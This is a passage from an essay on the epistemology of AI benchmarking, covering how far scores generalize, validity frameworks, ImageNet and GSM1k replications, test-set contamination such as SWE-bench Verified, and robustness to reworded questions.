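This distinction shows that Voudouris and colleagues describe the causal basis they require too broadly. For mathematical ability, they say it is the model's parameters and architecture, which combine with the problem to cause a correct or incorrect answer. But the same parameters and architecture cause everything else the model does, so any frozen model would meet the requirement for any capability. To support a claim about longer numbers, the causal basis must be something narrower that operates in both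 the short sums and the long ones.

Each kind of stability can exist without the other. An update may shift all of a model's weights slightly but leave its way of adding intact, so the model keeps its thick stability though its particular settings have changed. Even a single cause has limits, such as the calculator's eight places, so an evaluator who has established that one procedure produces all the right answers still needs some idea of where that procedure stops working.

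A model's right answers may also have more than one cause, each with its own range of inputs. Suppose the addition model recalls the answers to sums of up to three digits and calculates the rest. Its 191 right answers out of 200 on the shorter problems are then evidence about its memory, and an evaluator who wants to know about six-digit numbers should look only at the 200 longer problems, where it got 169 right.

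## Views on which each claim needs its own licence

An evaluator who wants to know how well a model does six-digit sums can test it on some without first deciding whether "can add" names a real property of the model. Several psychologists and philosophers think evaluation should generally work like this, with separate evidence for each claim. They disagree about what the evidence should look like, and about whether evaluators need to define a word such as "reasoning" before testing for it.

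### Defining a capability by its relations

In 1955, Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a psychological attribute gets its meaning from a nomological (lawlike) network, a web of expected relations to tasks and to other attributes. On this view, researchers can define reasoning without knowing what it consists of. It might be whatever helps people with syllogisms, tends to be better in people with good working memory, and has little to do with emotional intelligence.

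Freiesleben doubts that language models have capabilities in the essentialist's sense, but argues that this framework is the best available for testing them. Evaluators who use it make no claim about what exists inside the model, but "this model reasons well" still has implications that could turn out to be false. He illustrates a four-step design process with reasoning as the example.

1. Researchers write down the network before they write any tests. Freiesleben borrows one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top that accounts for the correlations between capabilities. Reasoning is connected to tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. In his simplified example, it should also correlate positively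 with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence.
2. They build a benchmark for each task. A sequence item might ask what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items have to represent the task and meet the usual holdout conditions, and the scores should agree with those from another sequence benchmark that somebody built independently. If a company wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, they also have to predict success at filling in tax forms.
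3. They combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, calculate it for every model on a leaderboard, and do the same for the other capabilities. Then they check whether the expected correlations appear and whether the unexpected ones are absent. If reasoning scores rose and fell with emotional intelligence, the "reasoning" items might be rewarding something else, such as an understanding of the characters in the word problems.
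4. They resolve any conflicts between the network and the results, and go back to an earlier step if necessary.

According to Freiesleben, some studies suggest that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either benchmark might be flawed. The models might have memorised the reasoning items, for example. Or both tests might be sound, and the two abilities might not go together in language models as they do in people. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because the failed prediction that both scores would be similar depended on all these assumptions at once. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

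Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is sensible, but researchers who always revised the test until the right correlations appeared would never discover that the network was wrong. Revising the network has a drawback too, since it changes what "reasoning" means. Two laboratories with different networks could disagree about whether a model reasons well while agreeing about everything it does.

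Starting from a theory of human abilities is also questionable. Freiesleben defends it by arguing that people who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person, so the technical meaning should stay close to the ordinary one. He accepts that the network for language models may turn out to be different.

Borsboom objected more generally that hardly any psychological term can be defined by its relations to others. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have had to work with sparse networks because testing the same people on many attributes is difficult. Running another benchmark on the same model is much easier.

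Correlations between tests can still mislead, however many there are. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with each other much as the theories behind the questionnaires predict. For example, the correlation between sexism and racism was 0.47. But the models' rankings by questionnaire score didn't match their rankings by behaviour in matched practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This is compatible with Freiesleben's view, which also asks for evidence that scores predict practical outcomes, but it means that finding the expected correlations between tests can't replace that evidence.

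A network can also fail to support the claim about longer numbers even when scores on short and long sums correlate perfectly. Suppose that every model on a leaderboard scores exactly 60 points lower on long sums than on short ones. A model that gets 90% of short sums right then gets only 30% of long ones right. An evaluator who knew about the gap could predict a new model's score on long sums from its score on short ones, but only because somebody had already tested other models on long sums.

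### One benchmark, several inferences

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the argument-based account of validity in educational testing. On this account, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not of the test itself, so a score of 90% can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies this to machine learning with the schema

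M(F) ∧ A → I.

To draw an inference from the measured performance of a set of models, the researcher first states the inference and works out which further assumptions would make it valid. They then collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka demonstrate the procedure on the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition to predict outcomes for American teenagers at age 15. These outcomes included school grades, whether the household had suffered material hardship, and a measure of perseverance called grit. The data came from a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years.

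The organisers received 160 models, and all did badly. On the scoring scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether someone had been laid off. A score of 0.23 means the squared error was 23% lower than when guessing the average, so the typical error was only about 12% smaller.

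Freiesleben and Zezulka break the argument that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable into a series of steps. They add another step for anyone who wants to base a policy on that conclusion.

| Step | What it would establish here | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The models would do as badly on other families from the same population | The usual holdout conditions |
| Extrapolation | They would do as badly on other benchmarks of life outcomes | Results are similar on related problems and populations, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
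| Conceptualization | They would do as badly at predicting life outcomes in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data cover its range, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are varied enough and the data large enough, and no important information is missing |
| Decision | Officials should act on the result in some particular way | The decision rule reflects the costs and benefits, treats groups fairly, and has no harmful wider effects |

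The first step is well supported, because the organisers scored the models on survey data they had not yet released. The rankings were much less reliable than the overall result. When researchers resampled the evaluation data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time. This would undermine a claim about which model was best, but it hardly affects the claim that all the models performed poorly.

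The evidence for extrapolation is mixed. Other researchers have also found it hard to predict reoffending and long-term unemployment. But one study predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with a score of 0.53 on the same scale, and another predicted which students would drop out with high accuracy. "Life outcomes" may be too varied a category to have one level of predictability. The families in the challenge were also poorer than average, and fifteen is a volatile age.

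The claim that no model could do better has even less support. The data set had 12,942 features but only 4,242 families, which may have been too few for the models to learn from. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One child had done better than predicted because of a strong social network outside the immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. A model with that information might have made a better prediction.

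Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude more narrowly that, with the data researchers typically have, predictions of many individual outcomes will beat chance but remain poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. They think this is reason enough to be cautious about using such predictions in public policy. If the conclusion is wrong, they add, officials who underestimate predictability may miss chances to help people, while those who overestimate it may spend public money on algorithms that don't work.

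The same steps fit the claims about addition. The same-source claim is a generalization, the longer-numbers claim is an extrapolation, and "the model can add" is a conceptualization. But extrapolation mainly requires that performance stay similar across related problems. For longer numbers, this means that the model does about as well on long sums as on short ones. That is what the evaluator wanted to show, so someone with good evidence for it hardly needs the original 400 results.

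An evaluator may need only something weaker than this condition, such as evidence about how quickly success declines with length. Either way, evaluators can use the framework to identify which assumption they are missing, but they have to look elsewhere for a reason to believe it.

### Sound studies that don't add up

Kane compares a validity argument to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds accepts the argument-based account but points out that this comparison assumes the links are joined. Evidence about an AI system usually comes from different organisations. A developer tests the model, another company builds a product from it, and a customer studies how well its own staff catch the product's mistakes. Reynolds's principle is that the inference from each organisation's evidence can be well supported even if the combined inference is not.

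In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by an application that searches for its own sources. Both results could be correct while a fifth of the reviewed memos had a serious defect, if the application missed a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, on 20% of requests. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers were checking for invented citations, not missing cases.

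Reynolds suggests checking for such gaps by comparing five things at every join: the system, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the time period. In this example, the system changes from a model to a search application, and the outcome changes from correct answers to invented citations. Describing both studies as being about "legal tasks" doesn't connect them.

Two studies can match in all five respects and still not combine. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* whether a draft has a defect, and *Z* whether the final memo has one after a lawyer's review. For any given population of cases,

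P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*),

where the sum runs over the possible values *d* of the draft outcome. The second factor is how often systems with that benchmark score produce each kind of draft. The first is how often the final memo is defective given both the draft outcome and the benchmark score. A study of lawyers' reviews will usually provide only P(*Z* | *D*), which leaves out the benchmark score. An evaluator can safely substitute it if the benchmark score reveals nothing more about the final memo once the draft outcome is known.

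Suppose a high-scoring system and a low-scoring system each produce 1,000 drafts, of which 100 and 400 are defective, and lawyers catch 450 of the 500 defects, or 90%. If that rate held for both systems, 10 defective memos would remain from the high-scoring system and 40 from the low-scoring one. But suppose the low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, while the high-scoring one mostly leaves out relevant cases, which is harder to notice. The lawyers might then catch 392 of the low-scoring system's 400 defects and only 58 of the high-scoring system's 100. The overall catch rate would still be 90% and both studies would be accurate, but 42 defective memos would remain from the high-scoring system and only 8 from the low-scoring one.

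Reynolds finds a real example of a missing link in the marketing of legal research tools. Vendors inferred that their products' answers would be free of hallucinations because the products retrieve documents from a trusted database. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Reynolds cites an evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools, and incomplete answers on more than 60% for Thomson Reuters.

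Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal queries to each legal research product they tested in spring 2024 and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one query in six. A second Thomson Reuters product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated on a third. One of its answers stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the United States Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

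Reynolds is less accurate about the incomplete answers, which he treats as cases of the omission problem in his own example. This confuses two different outcomes, a kind of mistake his own audit is designed to catch. Magesh and colleagues used "incomplete" for refusals and for correct answers without citations. Such answers made up 18% of responses from Lexis+ AI, 25% from Westlaw and 62% from Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a limited set of articles by the company's own lawyers. The researchers counted partial answers as correct if the information in them was right, so an answer that omitted a controlling case could still count as accurate. Their study therefore doesn't show how often these products leave out an important authority.

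### The law firm's own test

Reynolds also describes how a careful customer could test a system. An employment-law group in Ontario wants to use a legal assistant for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get. The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind that it did not use to set up the system. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo should cite. Lawyers then review the drafts in the usual way, and others score the final memos. The firm will accept the system for a type of request if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos are defective, and if no memo contains a citation that can't be traced to a source.

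In Reynolds's invented results, 38 of the 200 drafts on termination clauses have a defect, but only one defect remains after review. The upper confidence limit is 2.35%, so the firm can use the system for these requests. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two defects remain and the limit rises to 3.11%. This result is not enough for the system to pass, but it doesn't show that the system fails, so the firm would need more cases to decide. On notice periods, 18 final memos are defective and two citations don't lead to a source, so the system fails.

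None of these conclusions depends on the developer's benchmark score, and the firm's results don't support the benchmark either. The firm tested only one system, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some memos were better than others. To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests. Reynolds calls the firm's approach "replacement" because it replaces an argument from the benchmark with direct evidence about the intended use.

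### Local facts instead of a universal rule

The accounts so far list the kinds of evidence a claim needs, but don't explain why the same amount of evidence can support one generalisation strongly and another hardly at all. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, argues that there is no universal rule of induction to explain this difference. On his material theory of induction, facts about the particular subject license each inference.

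Norton compares the inference that all bismuth melts at a certain temperature, because some samples do, with an inference of the same form about wax. Chemists need only a few samples to be confident about bismuth, but many samples of wax would not tell them much about the next one. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) explains that the bismuth inference is strong because bismuth is a chemical element and elements generally have fixed melting points, which substances such as wax generally lack.

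*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes a licence of this kind as a defeasible reason to believe that a sample is representative of its target population. This brings the material theory close to the sampling view. A random draw can provide such a reason, but the chemist has a different one and doesn't need to choose pieces of bismuth at random.

In the addition case, a program filled in the templates at random, and that fact licenses the claim about untested problems from the same source. Claims about longer numbers need other facts, such as how a calculator's circuit works or where a program's lookup table ends. If the table ends at 99,999, Goodman's odd description, "adds up to five digits, otherwise fails", is the right one to project, and a general preference for simple or familiar words would not have revealed that.

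For a language model, an evaluator needs to know whether addition is more like bismuth or wax. The corresponding fact might be that models which are reliable on five-digit sums are generally about as reliable on six-digit ones. Somebody would have to study many models to establish this, just as chemists had to study many elements before they could rely on their fact about elements.

This invites the regress objection that Sober's local assumptions also face, because people learn licensing facts by further inferences, which need licensing facts of their own. Norton distinguishes three versions of it:

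- The licensing facts would have to become more and more general, with no acceptable place to stop. Norton replies that support in a mature science doesn't run up a ladder of generality. It runs in all directions, so tracing it back leads through much of the science instead of to ever broader principles.
- Nobody could make a first inference, because no licensing fact would be available yet. Norton replies that scientists can adopt a hypothesis provisionally and use it to license an inference, provided that they later find independent support for the hypothesis.
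- The chains of support would eventually form circles. Norton agrees that they do but denies that this is always harmful. Thermometer makers, for instance, can use known melting points to calibrate the instruments that chemists use to measure melting points. A circle is a problem only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined, and Norton thinks that scientists can fix either problem by ordinary means.

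Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, describes the material theory as ending the regress because facts, unlike beliefs, don't need justification. On this reading, the circuit in the calculator makes the inference good whether or not anyone has looked at it. But this doesn't help an evaluator who has to tell a customer why the inference is good, because the evaluator needs to know about the circuit. Norton also accepts in his book that licensing facts need their own support.

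His longer reply is persuasive for chemistry, where thousands of results support one another. AI evaluation has far fewer established facts, so its inferences have to rely more on provisional hypotheses. An evaluator could adopt the hypothesis that the odds of success halve with each extra digit and predict a 67% success rate on six-digit sums. They would then have to find support for the hypothesis to meet Norton's standard, and the obvious way is to test some six-digit sums.

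### Does "reasoning" need a definition first?

Freiesleben objects that defenders of the argument-based account explain how to justify conclusions from a score but say little about what the score measures. This omission may not matter for addition, but it does for reasoning or morality, where researchers disagree about what the words mean. He notes that Kane himself thought inferences about such theoretical attributes typically need a nomological network.

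Reynolds replies that he isn't defining reasoning or inferring that any model has it. The law firm can find out how many memos are defective whether or not the model reasons, or anyone claims it does. Even if Freiesleben's network were complete, the firm would still need to know whether the results held for a different system with a search engine attached, and whether its lawyers caught the mistakes.

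Reynolds is right about the firm, because a written rule for which requests count takes the place of a definition. The bare claim that "the model can reason" comes with no such rule. To test it, we need to know whether it implies success at planning a journey or at following a legal argument, which a network would specify. Freiesleben also accepts that the approaches can complement each other. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, he and Zezulka also require claims about the capabilities of language models to have a theory of the capability and its relations to others, and test data that cover the observable performances to which the theory connects it.

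Norton also disagrees with the others more fundamentally, although none of them emphasises it. Freiesleben and Zezulka want general conditions that researchers can reuse across many subjects. If Norton is right, a list of such conditions can remind researchers where to look, but quite different facts will satisfy them in chemistry and in AI evaluation, and those facts are what license the generalisation.

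### Could the evaluator just sample the intended use?

If the firm can test 200 of its own requests, a network or a longer argument would probably add little. For a claim about how often a fixed system succeeds in an existing use, direct sampling is usually simpler and safer. A network might license a prediction that a model with good reasoning scores will also have good working memory, but running the working-memory benchmark would be easier.

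Sampling helps less when the intended use doesn't exist yet or the system is about to change. The firm's 200 results don't cover next year's version of the model, and Reynolds counts any claim about that version as unresolved. A firm choosing among 30 products also can't easily have lawyers check hundreds of memos from each. It might test 12 of them, find that benchmark scores predict defects on its own requests, and use the scores to choose among the other 18. The firm would then be making a claim about systems whose memos nobody there has seen, but the claim's licence would still come largely from a sample, this time of systems. If most of the 12 products use versions of the same model, they provide much less evidence than 12 unrelated products would.

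Norton's theory even allows predictions about cases outside the population sampled. Chemists can state the melting point of bismuth that is still underground, and someone who understands a calculator's circuit can predict its answer to a sum that no user will ever enter. To predict a language model's answers to long sums in the same way, an evaluator would need to know a fact about the model that licenses the prediction, as the circuit does for the calculator.

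## Whether scores hold on new, reworded and real inputs

Evaluators can measure how well a benchmark score generalises without first settling what a capability is. They can test the same models again on inputs that differ from the benchmark in a known way. New items made by the original method differ least. The original questions with different wording or numbers differ more, and the requests that people send to a system in use differ most.

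The four views lead to different expectations. Someone who relies on sampling expects a score to stay within its margin of error if the new items come from the same population, and has no expectation if they don't. A nominalist expects whatever has held for earlier models to hold again. An essentialist expects a model that can add to keep adding correctly when a problem mentions barrels instead of crates, because the wording doesn't affect whatever produces the answers. Someone who wants each claim justified separately won't be surprised if one conclusion from a score holds and another fails.

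### ImageNet, collected a second time

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they collected pictures uploaded to Flickr, the original source, during about the same period. They then gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions as before for picking out the pictures that showed a given object. The new set had 10,000 pictures. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures, they collected 2,000.

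Every model did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Sampling error on 10,000 pictures is at most about one point, so it can't explain drops this large. But the order of the models hardly changed, as a few of the ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
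| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Multiplying a model's accuracy on the old ImageNet pictures by 1.11 and subtracting 20.2 points predicts its accuracy on the new ones well. A model that scored 80% on the old pictures should get about 69% on the new ones, and one that scored 70% should get about 57%. The better model therefore keeps its lead and extends it slightly.

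Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

Here *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, *D* and *D′* are the populations behind them, and *L* is the error rate. The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning on the old test pictures, the middle one is the effect of any difference between the two populations, and the last is ordinary sampling error, which is too small to matter.

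### How reuse can spoil a test

The first bracket worried people most, because a test can become worthless through reuse even if nobody cheats in the usual sense. Suppose a benchmark has 400 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who knows nothing about the subject can submit any number of answer sheets and see each score. They submit 400 random sheets, most of which score within a few points of 50%. They then reverse all the answers on each sheet that scored below half, which raises the average score to about 52%. Finally, they make a new sheet by taking the majority answer to each question across the 400 sheets. This sheet will get about 79% of the questions right, although the competitor would still be guessing on new questions.

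The random sheets' scores were unbiased, but the final sheet's score was inflated because the competitor built it from earlier scores on the same questions. Researchers do a milder version of this when they test changes on a benchmark and keep those that raise the score. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues worked out how much a test set can be reused this way before its scores become unreliable. The same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, which shows competitors a new score only when it beats their previous best by a clear margin, so the competitor with the random sheets would learn almost nothing.

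The later ImageNet models' scores fell least. If tuning had inflated the scores, these models should have fallen furthest, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why tuning had so little effect. Researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they only notice clear improvements. Or the models people build may be too alike for anyone to pick one that merely suits the test. The experiment can't exclude the possibility that tuning inflated every model's score by about the same number of points, but it makes tuning an unlikely explanation for most of the fall.

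The remaining explanation is a difference between the populations. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers had picked each picture as an example of its class, and used these shares to build three versions of the new test set. In the version behind the results above, an average of 73% of workers chose each picture, close to the 71% for the original ImageNet pictures, and average accuracy fell by about 12 points. In a second version the share was 85%, and accuracy fell by only 3 points. In the third, made from the pictures workers chose most often, the share was 93% and accuracy rose by 2 points. All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same website, yet the choice of version moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the range across nearly all the modern networks in the study.

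Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias that made even the closest match less close than it looked. The matching relied on the share of workers who picked each picture, but only about ten workers judged each one, so a picture that seven of them picked may be one that only six in ten workers would pick in general. Flickr searches return many poor pictures, so such overestimates are common among the candidates, and the new set ended up harder than its measured shares suggested. After remeasuring the shares and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point fall.

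So most of the apparent failure to generalise came from drawing the new inputs from a different population. This doesn't refute the sampling view, but it makes the view harder to apply to benchmarks like these. A careful team with good documentation tried to sample ImageNet's population again, and the mismatch lowered scores by about as much as five years of progress had raised them.

Rankings hold up better than accuracy scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reviews several later comparisons with other image sets, in which accuracy often dropped sharply but the order of the models stayed nearly the same. In some of these studies the researchers retrained each design on the new images, so the results are more about ways of building models than about particular trained models. A stable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between designs, but it doesn't much help a hospital that needs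 to know how often the best design makes a mistake.

### New school mathematics problems

Developers train language models on a large part of the internet, which is also where people publish benchmarks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested whether this had inflated scores on GSM8k, a public set of word problems much like the ones about crates. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

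The researchers tried to make the new problems match those in GSM8k. Writers aimed for the same number of solution steps, and the researchers discarded problems until the answers were of similar size, because models have more trouble with larger numbers. People who were shown four GSM8k problems and one new one, and paid to spot the new one, succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

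Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, scored lower on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so a fall didn't mean that a model had only memorised answers.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had memorised the GSM8k problems. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on, so they compared the probability each model gave to the problems with how far its score fell. The rank correlation was 0.36. (They also label this number r², which would imply a correlation of 0.6, but they describe it in their analysis as the correlation itself.) Memorisation therefore seems to explain only part of the falls. One of the models whose scores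 fell most gave the old problems a fairly low probability, and another family of models gave them a high probability but its scores hardly fell. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by training it on similar problems, or by reusing the benchmark to choose which of many saved versions to release.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a set like GSM1k a matched control, and defines a model's inflation gap as its public score minus its score on the control. The gap for one model is hard to interpret, since the new items may just be harder. Differences between models' gaps are more informative, because harder items should lower every model's score. The best evidence that the Phi models' public scores were inflated is that their scores fell on the control when other models' scores didn't.

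Two benchmarks from 2026 come with a private half that developers have never seen. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, compared 47 model configurations on its public and private parts. The two sets of ability estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public part. This is strong evidence that the models' ranking holds on unseen tasks, but it may be weaker evidence that their level of performance does, because estimates of this kind usually allow for the difficulty of the tasks. If the difficulties are estimated from the same models' answers, a leak that helped every model equally would make the public tasks look easier without raising the ability estimates.

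*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use outside tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public tasks, and the gap between public and private scores ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. The researchers decline to call this evidence of leakage, which seems right. At a success rate of 60%, scores on two random sets of 500 tasks would differ by about three points by chance, and easier public tasks would widen the gap for every model. The differences between companies are harder to explain in these ways, but the comparison included few models.

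### Leaked questions can reverse a ranking

Rankings hold up when all the scores are inflated by a similar amount, but not when only one model has seen the answers. *CoEval* (2026) demonstrated this with a small Qwen model trained to memorise 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on those questions, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, it scored 74%, behind GPT-4o mini at 81%.

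Part of the small model's 26-point drop occurred because the fresh questions were harder for it. Before the extra training, it scored 62.5% on the old questions and 53% on the fresh ones, a gap of about ten points. That leaves about 16 points for memorisation. The extra training also raised its score on fresh questions from 53% to 74%, so the model learned as well as memorised.

Leaks also happen outside the laboratory. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some publicly released base models (models that have not had their final training) could reproduce whole test questions and their reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

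The most prominent case is SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks that Qiu also examined. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each item starts from a real problem reported and fixed in a public software project. A model receives the report and the old code and writes its own fix. It passes if tests that used to fail now succeed and tests that used to succeed still do. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of these items and kept 500 as a cleaner set.

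OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that flawed tests, rather than the model's limitations, were to blame in 59.4% of cases. OpenAI also concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the problems in training.

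At least 82 of the 500 items were faulty, but 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark because the auditors chose problems that a strong model kept failing. Some of the tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the report never mentioned. A good programmer will usually fail such an item, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass it. As models improve, skill alone won't solve a growing share of the items they still fail, so further gains on those items are more likely to come from memory.

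Other researchers found more direct signs of exposure. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a study in which models recalled the location of the relevant file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench projects, compared with up to 53% for other projects. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the items it judged contaminated, the scores of the ten leading systems fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on a related benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the fall was under 10% for problems that take a person less than an hour but over 20% for problems that take one to four hours, so the original scores were most misleading about long, difficult tasks.

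Replacing the benchmark has proved difficult. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, and the best systems then solved almost all the tasks in the revised version. This version stops models from looking up answers during the test but not from remembering them, since the original fixes were public before developers trained the models.

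Developers now try to screen for memorised solutions. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excludes problems that show signs of memorisation from its main reported scores. *SWE Atlas* compared models' successful solutions with the original programmers' code and found little overlap, which counts against word-for-word recall. A model could still reproduce the idea behind a memorised fix in different code.

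Both nominalists and essentialists can explain why leaks matter. An essentialist would say that the right answers had the wrong cause, which is absent on new items. A nominalist would say that passing items a model has seen has predicted its performance on unseen ones poorly in the past. Both need to find out which items leaked, and they can't do that from the score.

### The same problem with different numbers

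Evaluators can also keep a question and change its details. Srivastava and colleagues turned benchmark problems into small programs that produce a new version, with slightly different numbers, for every test. Zhang and colleagues point out that such programs cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because every version has the same structure. The problems in GSM1k are more varied, but it is harder to match them to the original benchmark.

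In the best-known experiment of this kind, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) used GSM8K problems to build GSM-Symbolic, the set of templates that Qiu later used. Scores varied from one set of versions to another, and they fell when only the numbers changed. They fell much further when an irrelevant remark was added to the problem. This is a problem for an essentialist, because a model that works out the answer should do equally well whether a warehouse holds 4,120 crates or 3,870.

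A model may still score lower if the new numbers are larger or need more carrying, so Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers. A lower score after the numbers change shows that the original score doesn't transfer unchanged, but only a comparison at equal difficulty can show that the model relied on the original numbers. The models in these experiments are now old, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current models.

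### The same question in different words

Rewording a question should lower scores less than changing its numbers, since the answer stays the same. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU so that they referred to their subject indirectly. Six models' scores fell by an average of 7.0 points. They fell by 19.8 points in law and ethics, where the researchers also found the most leaked questions. But an indirect question can simply be harder to understand. The law and ethics figures also rest on few questions, since the 100 questions were spread over six subjects.

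Jo and Wilson designed a more systematic experiment around an explicit assumption. They write a model's score on an item as

φ = θ + *s*(*x*) + ε,

where θ is the model's true score on the underlying question, *s*(*x*) is the effect of the particular wording *x*, and ε is random error. They assume that the wording effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. Without some assumption like this, nobody could separate θ from *s*(*x*), because a low score could come from a weak model or an unlucky wording.

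If θ means average performance over natural wordings, the assumption that wording effects average to zero is true by definition, so it tells us little. An essentialist takes θ to be something in the model, and then the assumption could be false. Every natural wording of a question might bias the model's answers in the same direction, and averaging over more wordings would then never reveal its ability.

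Jo and Wilson tested seven open models with one to seven billion parameters on eight tasks, including choosing the longer of two words, spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid. For each question, they drew 20 rewordings from a hand-checked collection. For example, "Which word has more letters, 'fit' or 'rice'?" might be reworded to ask which word is longer. They also shuffled the answer options where there were any. They compared the average score over the 20 versions with the average over 20 runs of the original.

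A model's score on the original wording differed from its average across wordings by up to 15 points, in either direction. On the rhyming task, the original wording made one Llama model look worse than its average and two other models look better, so no single correction would fix the benchmark for every model. On individual questions, a typical rewording moved a model's success rate 10 to 50 points from its average for that question.

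Some rankings changed too. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family in the original wording, but scored lower than it when the researchers averaged over rewordings. The task has only 146 questions, so chance may have contributed. Still, the reversals are a reason not to assume that rankings will hold on every benchmark because they held on ImageNet. The ImageNet models' original accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, and models that far apart are less likely to change places.

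At least one rewording may have changed the question itself. Jo and Wilson's example for the rhyming task first asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The reworded version offers "bear" and "wear", both of which rhyme with it. This may only be a misprint in the paper, but a paraphrase can easily alter a question in this way.

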